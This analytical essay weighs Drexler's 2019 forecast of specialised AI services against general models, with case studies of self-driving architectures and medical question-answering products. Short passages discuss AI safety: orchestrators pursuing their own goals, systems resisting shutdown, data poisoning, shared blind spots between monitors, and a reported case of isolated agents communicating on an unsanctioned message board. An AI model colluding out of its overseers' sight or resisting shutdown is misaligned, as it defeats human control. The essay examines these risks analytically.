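Drexler proposes that many services use the same component. A theoretical physics service, for example, could call a mathematics service. This avoids building the same ability twice, but only if the component can supply what the other services need through an interface. The electricity tariffs for the council's two reports would be easy to supply this way because they would fit on a page. Common sense is harder to request because a service may not detect the need for it.

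El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation but discuss a statistical argument for learning from different subjects together. It rests on Stein's paradox, which concerns three or more quantities that may have nothing to do with one another. Suppose three services each measure one quantity, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimates are the measurements themselves, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. But multiplying all three by

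1 − 1 / (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃²)

gives a smaller total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. If the measurements are 2, 3 and 1, the factor is 13/14, and the estimates become 1.86, 2.79 and 0.93. A particular estimate may get worse, and the total gain can be very small.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this result ignores the computing resources required and assumes that all the data are trustworthy. If a general system learns from one large pool of data, someone who plants false data in that pool can affect many tasks at once.

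### Who combines the services

For an unfamiliar task, an orchestrator has to choose the services and combine their results. Ngo thinks this orchestrator would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complex plans for long periods. If it also had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

In Drexler's view, coordinating work takes only a small part of the knowledge needed to do it, as with the manager of the chemical plant. The orchestrator could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo expected this answer and thought the real disagreement would then be whether a divided orchestrator could compete with a unified one. Boeing's experience with the 787 suggests that whoever combines the parts needs to know a lot about them, especially when the technology is new, but it doesn't show that all of this knowledge has to be in one place.

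Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Senior people might resist because, as Drexler points out, they want to keep their authority, but their company could still lose to a competitor that works faster without them.

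Peter McCluskey, another commentator Hanson quotes, considers a search for a cancer cure in which people check each subtask before AI carries it out. He thinks the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months. He had not found a realistic case in which such a delay would create a strong incentive to use an AGI agent, but he thought this one came uncomfortably close.

### How large the natural units are

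Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, expected structured collections of services to come first because they need less computing power. But he thought an AGI agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. End-to-end training had already overtaken more structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics.

Drexler asked what single task could train a system for both driving and conversation. Language models later avoided much of this difficulty, because predicting the next word in a large and varied body of text is a single training task that exercises many abilities.

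Hanson thinks Drexler and his critics really disagree about how "lumpy" tasks are. A lump is a set of tasks that one service can do much more efficiently than several. He notes that both sides regard the interfaces between services as easier to see and control than the inside of each service. Most of the system is therefore visible if the natural lumps are small, but if they are large, a single service might have enough scope to do great harm.

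Hanson compares the fear of large lumps with old predictions, such as those of Marx and Engels, that a few giant firms would come to run the economy. A firm has good reason to make something itself if buying it would involve the contracting costs that Coase described, or if the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions. Without such reasons, Hanson says, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He adds that inexperienced programmers overestimate how easy it is to build a large program without much structure. He therefore expects AI systems of much wider scope to need more internal structure than those of 2019.

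This history is good evidence about work that people plan and supervise. Dividing a firm or a program helps in large part because nobody can keep the whole of it in mind. Training can adjust all the parts of a neural network together without anyone understanding them, so the lesson may not apply to neural networks. Separate modules also may not appear by themselves. In the simulations by Clune and colleagues, they evolved only when there was a penalty on connections.

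### The forecast in December 2026

The strongest models are now general, and one model can translate a letter, write a program and answer a medical question. In 2019 Drexler expected the full range of human knowledge to be far too diverse for one system, and he found it hard to imagine what such generality would mean. His report does not discuss the now-standard approach of training one general model at great expense and then adapting it cheaply to many uses.

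The savings from this approach are economies of scope. Suppose it costs *S* to train a separate system for each task, *G* to train one general model, and *a* to adapt that model to each task. For *k* tasks, the general model is cheaper if

*G* + *k* × *a* < *k* × *S*

which means that *k* must be greater than *G* / (*S* − *a*). With invented costs of $1 billion for *G*, $20 million for *S* and $1 million for *a*, the general model is cheaper from 53 tasks upwards. For 1,000 tasks it costs $2 billion instead of $20 billion. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the systems, which may favour smaller specialists.

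Other parts of the forecast have held up better:

| Drexler's expectation in 2019 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research without a machine that rewrites itself | Largely right: AI does a growing share of the research, and developers use it to build the next models |
| Different abilities come from separately trained systems | Wrong for the strongest models |
| Broad products combine several components | Right for many products, but the components are often copies of one general model |
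| AGI agents offer little that services don't | Undecided: agents now do long and varied jobs, but mostly jobs that people set them |

Drexler's essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from around the turn of 2026, looks back on two years of articles. In it, he judged that AI had continued to develop in the direction he expected. He wrote that systems with several components had become dominant and orchestration central, and that most so-called agentic products organised work on particular tasks. He described AI as a pool of resources, in which people combine different models and copy them into thousands of roles.

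Drexler's proposal largely matches how people use AI. He was right that developers would split tasks among many systems, but wrong to expect that those systems would be specialists by training. A general model can fill many different roles; the agents in Anthropic's research product, for example, are all general Claude models. Ngo's forecast was better on shared abilities.

The answer also depends on how one defines specialisation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, however complex it is inside. By that definition, a general model becomes a specialised service when a company offers it only for translation. This makes Drexler's forecast look more successful, but the model's ability still comes from general training.

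### Bounded tasks and safety

Drexler cared about the division into services mainly because he thought it would make powerful AI safer. A system with almost any ambitious long-term goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it succeed, but neither would help a system that only has to translate a sentence. Drexler accepted this reasoning about long-term goals but denied that an AI needs such goals to be highly capable.

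Separate services also let developers test each one, limit the information it receives and watch what passes between it and the others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend giving every module only the access it needs, a long-standing rule in computer security. If someone breaks into a translation service that has no access to the internet or to other files, the damage is limited. The researchers contrast this with a 2023 break-in to Microsoft's closely connected cloud services, which may have endangered customers other than those attacked.

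These limits don't help if the next component accepts everything it receives without checking it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a language model can help spread a harmful message if a program sends the model's email replies unchecked. They also concede that tasks such as translation or recommending videos can't be fully specified, so nobody can prove in advance that a service does them correctly.

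Drexler's safety case relies heavily on services that check one another. In his later essay, rival systems propose and criticise plans, people choose among them, other systems carry out limited parts, and monitors look for problems. He argues that the whole can then be trustworthy even if some components aren't. How much the checking helps depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. But if half of the faults each one misses are always missed by both, and the other misses are independent, about 5.3% get through. Copies of the same general model are likely to share some blind spots, so the trend towards a few general models weakens this part of the safety case.

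Components may also have links that their designers didn't intend. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Drexler thinks competing roles, different training and restricted communication make harmful cooperation easy to disrupt. But in 2019 he warned that interacting services might start to behave like an agent, and called for more research on how to prevent it.

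An orchestrator with wide powers could undo much of the protection, because its own task would be unbounded even if each service it used had a bounded one. Drexler gives the example of a system that has access to the internet, including other AI services, and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices.

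## Self-driving cars: separate modules or one trained network

Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo doubted that Drexler's services would stay competitive, partly because end-to-end training had already overtaken more structured methods in several fields. Driving is a good test of that argument because engineers have built cars both ways. Some engineers divide the job into modules with interfaces that people specify, while others train one network to turn sensor data into a path for the car. Many current systems combine the two approaches.

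### From camera to brake pedal

A modular car has sensors and four modules that work in sequence. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser light, and radar measures speeds. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes the sequence. Here it is for a street where a pedestrian stands half hidden behind a parked van:

| Module | What it passes on | In this scene |
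|---|---|---|
| Perception | A list of objects with their types, positions, sizes and speeds | A parked van, 25 m ahead |
| Prediction | A likely path for each object over the next few seconds | The van stays where it is |
| Planning | A path for the car, with a time for each point | Straight past the van at 50 km/h |
| Control | Commands to the steering, motor and brakes | Hold this speed |

Suppose the perception module put the probability that the shape behind the van was a person at 40%, and its designers had set the threshold for the list at 50%. The pedestrian would be left off the list, so later modules would receive no information about them. The image also showed a foot under the van and a head turned towards the road, but the list can't record either detail. Kapse notes that a detector typically outputs only a box and a label, without the surrounding context.

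A planner that received the 40% could slow down just in case. With a half-second delay before hard braking, a car needs about 21 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 m from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead, only the slower car stops in time.

Engineers can add the probability to the interface, then the direction in which the person is looking, then any other detail they find missing after the next near miss. Parnas advised designers to hide details that other modules don't need, but nobody can list in advance which details a planner will never need on a city street.

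### Training the whole chain

In 1989 a small network called ALVINN steered a vehicle directly from camera and laser images. Current networks usually produce a path instead of a steering angle, for example six points half a second apart.

The main advantage of end-to-end training is that errors in the path can correct perception. Let perception turn sensor data *x* into a description *z* = *f*(*x*; θ), and let the planner turn that into a path *y* = *g*(*z*; φ), where θ and φ are the adjustable numbers inside each part. *L* measures how far the path is from the one a human driver took. Training adjusts θ according to

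∂*L*/∂θ = ∂*L*/∂*y* × ∂*y*/∂*z* × ∂*z*/∂θ

The middle factor is how much the path depends on each part of the description. If human drivers tend to brake when a foot is visible under a van, training can make *z* carry information about feet, even if no engineer specified it. An object list with a threshold prevents training from adjusting perception in response to the planner's mistake. A slight change in θ may raise the pedestrian's probability from 40% to 41%, but the list stays the same, so ∂*z*/∂θ is zero.

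The middle course is to keep the modules and train them together. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that learned lists of numbers, called queries, connect them. Each module also produces output that people can read, so training can minimise a weighted sum such as

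*L* = *L*(path) + λ₁ × *L*(objects) + λ₂ × *L*(forecasts)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the intermediate results count. Other developers keep perception separate and train only prediction and planning together. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), joint training helps more in these two steps, where data are scarcer.

The terms of the sum can pull the same parameters in opposite directions. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) tries to reduce such conflicts between perception and planning, and reports that this improved the driving of an existing end-to-end model.

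Joint training also doesn't guarantee that a car will allow for a hidden pedestrian. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows a case where SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, stopped tracking a road user as soon as another vehicle hid them completely, then planned a path that crossed theirs. The BeyondSight model keeps estimating where hidden road users are, but its designers had to build that in.

### Recorded drives and simulated ones

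In an open-loop test, a program receives recorded sensor data and is scored on the path it proposes. The recording follows the human driver's path regardless, so a bad proposal never puts the car in a bad position. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the program's path, and the next sensor data comes from wherever the car ends up.

Open-loop results favour joint training. *UniTeD* (2026) compares separate perception and planning with a unified version on NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans made from recorded scenes. The unified version scored 2.8 points higher on a 100-point scale.

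But a program can do well on recordings without driving well. On another recorded test, a small network given the car's own motion but no camera images averaged 0.35 m from the human path, while UniAD's planner averaged 0.65 m. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BridgeSim* that open-loop scores are much worse at predicting closed-loop driving once a simulation lasts longer than the few seconds a model plans ahead.

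The gap can be large when a car turns at a junction. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six end-to-end models in three photorealistic simulators. On recorded scenes, four of the models planned 86–95% of turns correctly by a strict rule. In closed loop, the six models completed an average of 36% of turns by a more lenient rule, compared with 88–100% for replays of human drives. In nine out of ten failures the car hit no other vehicle, and it often left the road.

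Gao and colleagues found that rotating the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise completed, each on one side only. Moving the car 5 cm sideways had almost no effect. Correcting the direction of each plan fixed about half of the failed turns on which the researchers tried it.

Human drivers seldom enter a junction badly, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. Gao and colleagues took a network designed to keep a car in its lane and trained part of it on recorded drives, then on situations its own driving had led to. Its success rate in the simulator used for training rose from 19% to 51% and then to 76%. When they left out the examples from its own driving, the rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the simulator. The poor turning therefore comes at least partly from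 the training data, so it is weak evidence against using a single network.

### Changing only the planner

The best controlled comparison keeps perception the same and changes only the planner. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, froze UniAD and replaced its final plan with plans from sixteen textbook methods. The methods received UniAD's readable outputs, including objects with six-second forecasts and the drivable parts of the road. The best method first searches for a path around stationary obstacles, then optimises steering and speed to keep clear of where each moving car is forecast to be at each moment.

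Look tested the planners in closed loop on 436 scenarios from HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets and adds cars to them. The score combines how much of the route the car completes with how safely and comfortably it drives. UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100, and nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, the best reaching 41.8. The best textbook planner hit a standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's. It had no advantage against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't include the swerve.

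So a hand-written planner can outscore a learned one that has richer information. But UniAD is an old model, and a newer learned one, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to pass a stationary car. On nuPlan, a simulator that does penalise this, Look's winner scored 81.6, while a textbook planner that follows the mapped route scored 90.0. HUGSIM scores may also depend less on perception than the simulator's realism suggests. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that, on part of HUGSIM, a model without cameras scored 32.2% and one with cameras scored 36.4%.

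Gao and colleagues cite another closed-loop test, which covered 28 kinds of dangerous event. A rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases, and the best of 20 learned systems succeeded in 62%. Such results are harder to interpret if the simulator gives the rule-based planner exact positions, as happens on nuPlan.

On the nuPlan benchmark, which gives every planner exact positions, planners that combine learning with rules do best. In traffic that reacts to the car, Diffusion Planner, a learned system, scored 82.8 alone and 92.9 with rule-based refinement. *Mosaic* (2026) finds the same pattern across the planners it compares. These results support using separate rules to check or improve a path, but they don't show whether perception should be separate too.

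### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve use

Waymo's current system is a hybrid of separate modules and one trained network. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its components exchange learned numerical representations, and training can adjust all the components together. One component combines sensor data for fast reactions. Another, a language model that also processes images, handles rare situations such as a burning vehicle. The system also produces readable descriptions of objects and road layouts, and a separate layer checks each proposed path.

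Waymo gives its reasons in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Many small modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, became impossible to maintain as the system grew. A single network that turned pixels into steering commands would be too hard to understand. But the separate check also depends on perception. If it relies on an object list that omits the pedestrian behind the van, it will approve the path.

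Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argued for a single network in an October 2025 post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. He conceded that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first, but called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". Some choices are also hard to write as rules, such as whether to drive around a puddle.

Wayve, a British company, sells driving software to carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that one large network makes economic sense because it spreads the cost over many applications, which is another example of economies of scope.

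The companies also differ in many other ways. The table draws on Waymo's two accounts and the notes to Elluswamy's talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Its information on Wayve comes from slides by Fabris and an announcement from the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | End to end, with readable outputs and a separate check | End to end | End to end, with a "safety-by-design architecture" |
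| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Depend on the vehicle |
| Detailed maps | Yes | No | No |
| Use | Driverless taxis in selected cities | Supervised driving in private cars; taxis in Austin, without a safety driver since early 2026, according to Elluswamy | Taxi trials with Uber from 2026; hands-off driving in private cars from 2027 |

### What crash records can show

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for an American insurers' institute, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities, using data from about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, Waymo had 1.28 per million miles and people had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (Collision Repair Mag, *Autonomous Advancement*). The difference ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where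 the sample was small (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026). The Waymo cars didn't use freeways, where 22% of people's police-reported crashes happen (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

This is good evidence that Waymo's service was safer than human driving on the roads it used. It doesn't show how much the architecture contributed, because the cars also had lidar, radar, detailed maps and an operating area that Waymo chose. The data end in 2024, and Waymo described its present system in December 2025, so the miles may not have been driven with that system.

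Tesla's figures are even less suitable for a comparison. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine reported crashes in about 500,000 taxi miles in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. That is 18 per million miles, or 14 times Waymo's rate. But Tesla's nine include minor incidents. Police would probably have heard about only 22% of the 736 crashes reported for Waymo's vehicles, and the same share of Tesla's would be two crashes, or about four per million miles. Two crashes are too few for a useful estimate.

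Even one company's mix of roads changes over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that crashes with Tesla's supervised system rose faster than miles driven, but also that the share of driving off highways rose from 36% to 42%. That shift could explain part of the increase in crashes per mile without any change in the software. To measure the effect of the architecture alone, a company would have to run both designs in the same cars, on the same streets and under the same supervision.

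### The Bitter Lesson

A more general argument supports the case for end-to-end driving. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use large amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Built-in knowledge may help during a typical research project, but it matters less a few years later because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, for example, massive search beat programs based on experts' understanding of the game. Sutton advised researchers to build in only methods that can discover the world's complexity. An object list seems to be the kind of human idea this advice would exclude.

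Speech recognition followed the same course. Older systems had separate parts for sounds, pronunciations and word sequences, and later networks learned to convert sound directly to text. But a wrong word in a transcript doesn't change the recording, so the whole task can be tested fairly on recorded speech. In driving, a steering error changes what the car encounters next, and recorded drives contain few examples of this. DeLong (2025), introducing a reprint of Sutton's essay, asks which problems the lesson applies to.

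Look's result is less at odds with Sutton than it seems, because the winning planner relies on search, which Sutton counted among the methods that benefit from computation. People chose what the planner should avoid, and an automatic search tuned the weights. Sutton's lesson is also about built-in knowledge rather than the number of parts, so a developer can follow it with several learned modules or ignore it inside a single network. End-to-end systems still contain much that people designed, such as UniAD's list of tasks, Waymo's two routes for fast and slow reasoning, and BeyondSight's memory of hidden road users.

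Modules also make faults easier to find. Look could swap UniAD's planner for the textbook planner only because the interface between perception and planning was readable. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of Look's runs. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner had caused the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the swap couldn't show which part had failed.

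Certification is harder still if driving is the only test. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive it about 300 million miles without one. A system with exactly that crash rate would have a 5% (e⁻³) chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation, so strictly the company would have to restart the count after each update. In a modular system, engineers who change only the control module and keep its interface can concentrate on testing that module, then run fewer whole-car tests to look for faults that appear only when the modules work together.

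## Medical question answering: specialised products against general models

A doctor with a clinical question can choose between a product made for doctors and a general model that also writes programs and translates letters. The most widely used specialised product in the United States is OpenEvidence, which had 703,265 active users in June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*. A leading competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, adds a chatbot to a reference work that many hospitals already use.

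Specialised products usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation. They search a collection of medical articles and guidelines, then pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer.

Specialised systems did better in early tests. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that small models trained on doctors' notes were better at processing clinical text than much larger general models that received only a few examples. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found that OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of questions, compared with 2–10% for general models. ChatRWD, a tool that runs new comparative studies on demand, did so for 58%. The reviewers could tell which system had written each answer, which may have affected their ratings.

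### The NYU study

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study with the opposite result, by researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on three sets of questions:

- 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- 500 tasks from HealthBench, a test by OpenAI that scores answers against physicians' criteria. A panel of three AI models did the grading.
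- 100 real questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's own version of GPT.

Twelve doctors rated the answers to the real questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors rated each answer. For this set, the researchers added the AI summaries in Google's search results, because doctors often see them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the scores:

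| System | Exam questions correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Doctors' mean rating |
|---|--:|--:|--:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

With 500 exam questions, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Claude answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, so chance could easily explain the gap. Gemini's lead of 39 questions over OpenEvidence is too large to be easily explained that way.

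The doctors' ratings differ less than the HealthBench scores. All six systems averaged above 3, and the gap between the lowest general model and OpenEvidence was 0.28 points. But the general models did better on most individual questions as well as on average, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

The reviewers' safety ratings showed no statistically significant differences. But in their written comments, the reviewers often noted that OpenEvidence and Google left out clinical details, including some that mattered for safety. They also found OpenEvidence's answers comparatively hard to follow.

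UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the real questions, while the general models refused 1–3%. These refusals may partly explain its low average score, depending on how they were marked. If each refusal received the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate gave would average about 3.68, close to the best general model's average.

### What the companies objected to

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, mainly because of possible contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a general model may have been trained on their questions and answers. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the journal's peer reviewers had raised a similar concern, and that the researchers added the real questions in response.

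The objection is a good reason to give the exam scores little weight. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence itself had advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam in 2025. By September 2026 the exam could hardly separate the best systems. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the company's new Darwin model answered all 660 questions correctly, while three newer general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%, which means the weakest of them missed about six questions.

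The companies also objected to HealthBench. OpenEvidence showed an example in which it lost 20% of the marks for not using a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, argued that AI graders tend to favour answers from related models. This could help explain GPT-5.2's high score on a test that OpenAI designed.

Neither objection applies to the real questions, because they had never been public and doctors graded the answers. UpToDate complained that this sample was small and that nobody else could repeat the test, since the researchers released only some of the questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, thinks the general models' fluency gave them an advantage with the reviewers, but she found this part of the study among the most convincing.

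OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. The researchers stand by their results and say they disclosed their relevant interests. Such a conflict could affect which questions researchers choose, but would have much less effect on ratings by doctors who don't know which system they are rating.

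### Later studies that favour the medical products

Three days after the NYU study came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). The results appeared within two weeks. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The researchers showed 149 doctors pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty and asked which answer was better.

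For each system, Feng and colleagues subtracted the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, but by a smaller margin than its users did.

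Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and when it gave the longer one, doctors rated it about even with its competitors on accuracy. OpenEvidence came out ahead whether its answer was longer or shorter.

The paper discloses that OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 completed the survey. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, and the statistician who analysed the ratings didn't know which system was which.

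Feng and colleagues also had doctors compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence again came first, with +14 on accuracy, although it had scored far below the general models on HealthBench in the NYU study. Some of the models were newer, and doctors using their own judgement had replaced AI graders with fixed criteria. When Feng and colleagues tried AI models as graders, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, as Bonis would expect. But the AI graders generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so favouritism probably can't explain the whole reversal.

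*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured potential harm using 100 cases based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists, with ten variants of each. Doctors, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An AI grader then checked which actions each system had recommended or left out.

In results from July 2026, four medical products, including OpenEvidence but not UpToDate, made potentially severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9–24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, the same fault NYU's reviewers had found in OpenEvidence.

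The instructions given to each system may explain some of this. When Wu and colleagues explicitly asked for a complete plan, the general models improved and the medical products got worse, probably because the products already had their own carefully written instructions. The medical products still led as a group. The grader also tended to count an action as missing if an answer only implied it, so a short answer to a colleague could look more dangerous than it was.

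| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions came from | Doctors using a hospital version of GPT | Doctors using OpenEvidence | Doctors writing to specialists |
| Graders | 12 doctors | 149 doctors, matched by specialty | AI, using doctors' ratings of each action |
| Higher scores | General models | OpenEvidence | Medical products |

In each of the first two studies, the system that performed best was of the kind doctors had originally put the test questions to. Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, says his hospital's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, whereas the questions from OpenEvidence were far longer. People learn how to question the tool they use, and they may take different problems to different tools. Neither kind of system had this advantage in the third study, so it is the best evidence that medical products can outperform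 general models at a demanding task.

In *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care*, Wolters Kluwer also tested its own product, UpToDate, against two general models on 1,669 questions. The general models' omission rates were 15% higher than UpToDate's. This agrees with the harm study, but the company chose both the test and the competitors.

Wu and colleagues also had general models review one another's answers, which improved results by 2.6 percentage points more than having a model review its own. This is some evidence that copies of one model share blind spots. Adding reviewers didn't always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model make the final revision.

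### Why general models can win inside a specialty

Answering a medical question mostly takes skills that other fields also use. To decide whether a patient with weak kidneys can take a certain drug, a system has to understand the question, notice that two facts conflict, calculate a dose and explain the answer clearly. A general model learns these skills from text in many fields, so Richard Ngo's argument about shared abilities applies within medicine too.

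General models also tend to get more training. Their developers can spread the cost over customers in many professions, while a medical company has to recover it from doctors or from advertisers who want to reach them. The NYU researchers suspect that, for many tasks, more training data and faster development help more than later specialisation on medical text.

Rapid improvement in general models can outweigh the benefit of specialisation. Suppose medical training adds 5 points to any model's score, and each year's general model scores 8 points more than the last. A medical product built on last year's model will be 3 points behind the new general model, even though the medical training helps. If the company repeats the training on the new model, its product will be 5 points ahead.

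Something similar happened in finance in 2023, when Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Bloomberg trained it on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. It did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published results with those of GPT-4, a general model. On a test of calculations from financial reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% of the questions correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT did slightly better at identifying the names of people, places and organisations.

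The financial text had probably helped, but a newer and more capable general model could overcome that advantage, especially on tasks that required reasoning. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its lead came from scale and how much from training on financial text.

### What is inside the products

The same problem affects the medical comparisons, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose which models they are built on. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* describes a system with several language models and more than 30 AI agents. OpenEvidence's chief executive has confirmed that its model was trained on the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to *OpenEvidence*, a 2026 review of the product. Either product could still be built on a general model.

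The studies therefore compare finished products rather than the effects of specialised and general training. If a medical product does worse than a general model, its retrieval may have fetched the wrong articles, its instructions may be poor, or its underlying model may be old. Researchers would have to test one model in four versions to find out what medical training contributes: alone, with retrieval, with extra medical training, and with both.

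OpenEvidence is specialised only relative to general models. It covers all of medicine, and doctors often use it for subjects outside their own training. About 70% of the questions surgeons ask it are about non-surgical topics.

Hospitals may also choose a product for reasons the NYU study didn't set out to measure, such as whether doctors can check its sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 OpenEvidence references and confirmed none as fabricated, but they didn't test whether the references supported the answers. Another reason is integration with electronic health records, which Wolters Kluwer (2025) promotes as a feature of UpToDate. Privacy doesn't clearly favour specialised products or general models, since hospitals can also buy general-model chatbots that their sellers say comply with US health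 privacy law. Legal responsibility for bad advice is still unsettled.

There is also little evidence on whether any of these tools makes patients healthier. In a trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote better treatment plans when they had access to AI, but they often left out good advice it gave them. A product that scores slightly lower could do more good if doctors find its advice easier to use.

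The evidence supports only the narrow conclusion that medical specialisation doesn't guarantee better answers than a general model. General models did better on one hospital's everyday questions, while medical products did better on OpenEvidence's questions and on full treatment plans. A hospital would learn more from a blind test on its own doctors' questions than from any published ranking.

Doctors can also use both. Adam Rodman, a doctor who studies medical AI and was a senior author on the harm study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion.

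## Small specialist models and the cost of sending each task to the right one

Each system in the medical comparisons had to answer every question alone. A company can instead choose a model for each task, which developers call routing, and send most tasks to a small specialist and the rest to a general model. The specialist is then useful even if it doesn't beat the best general model, as long as it does common tasks well enough at a much lower price and somebody notices when it fails. In 2026 the case for specialised AI rests mainly on this saving and on private data that the developers of general models don't have.

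### Microsoft's security model

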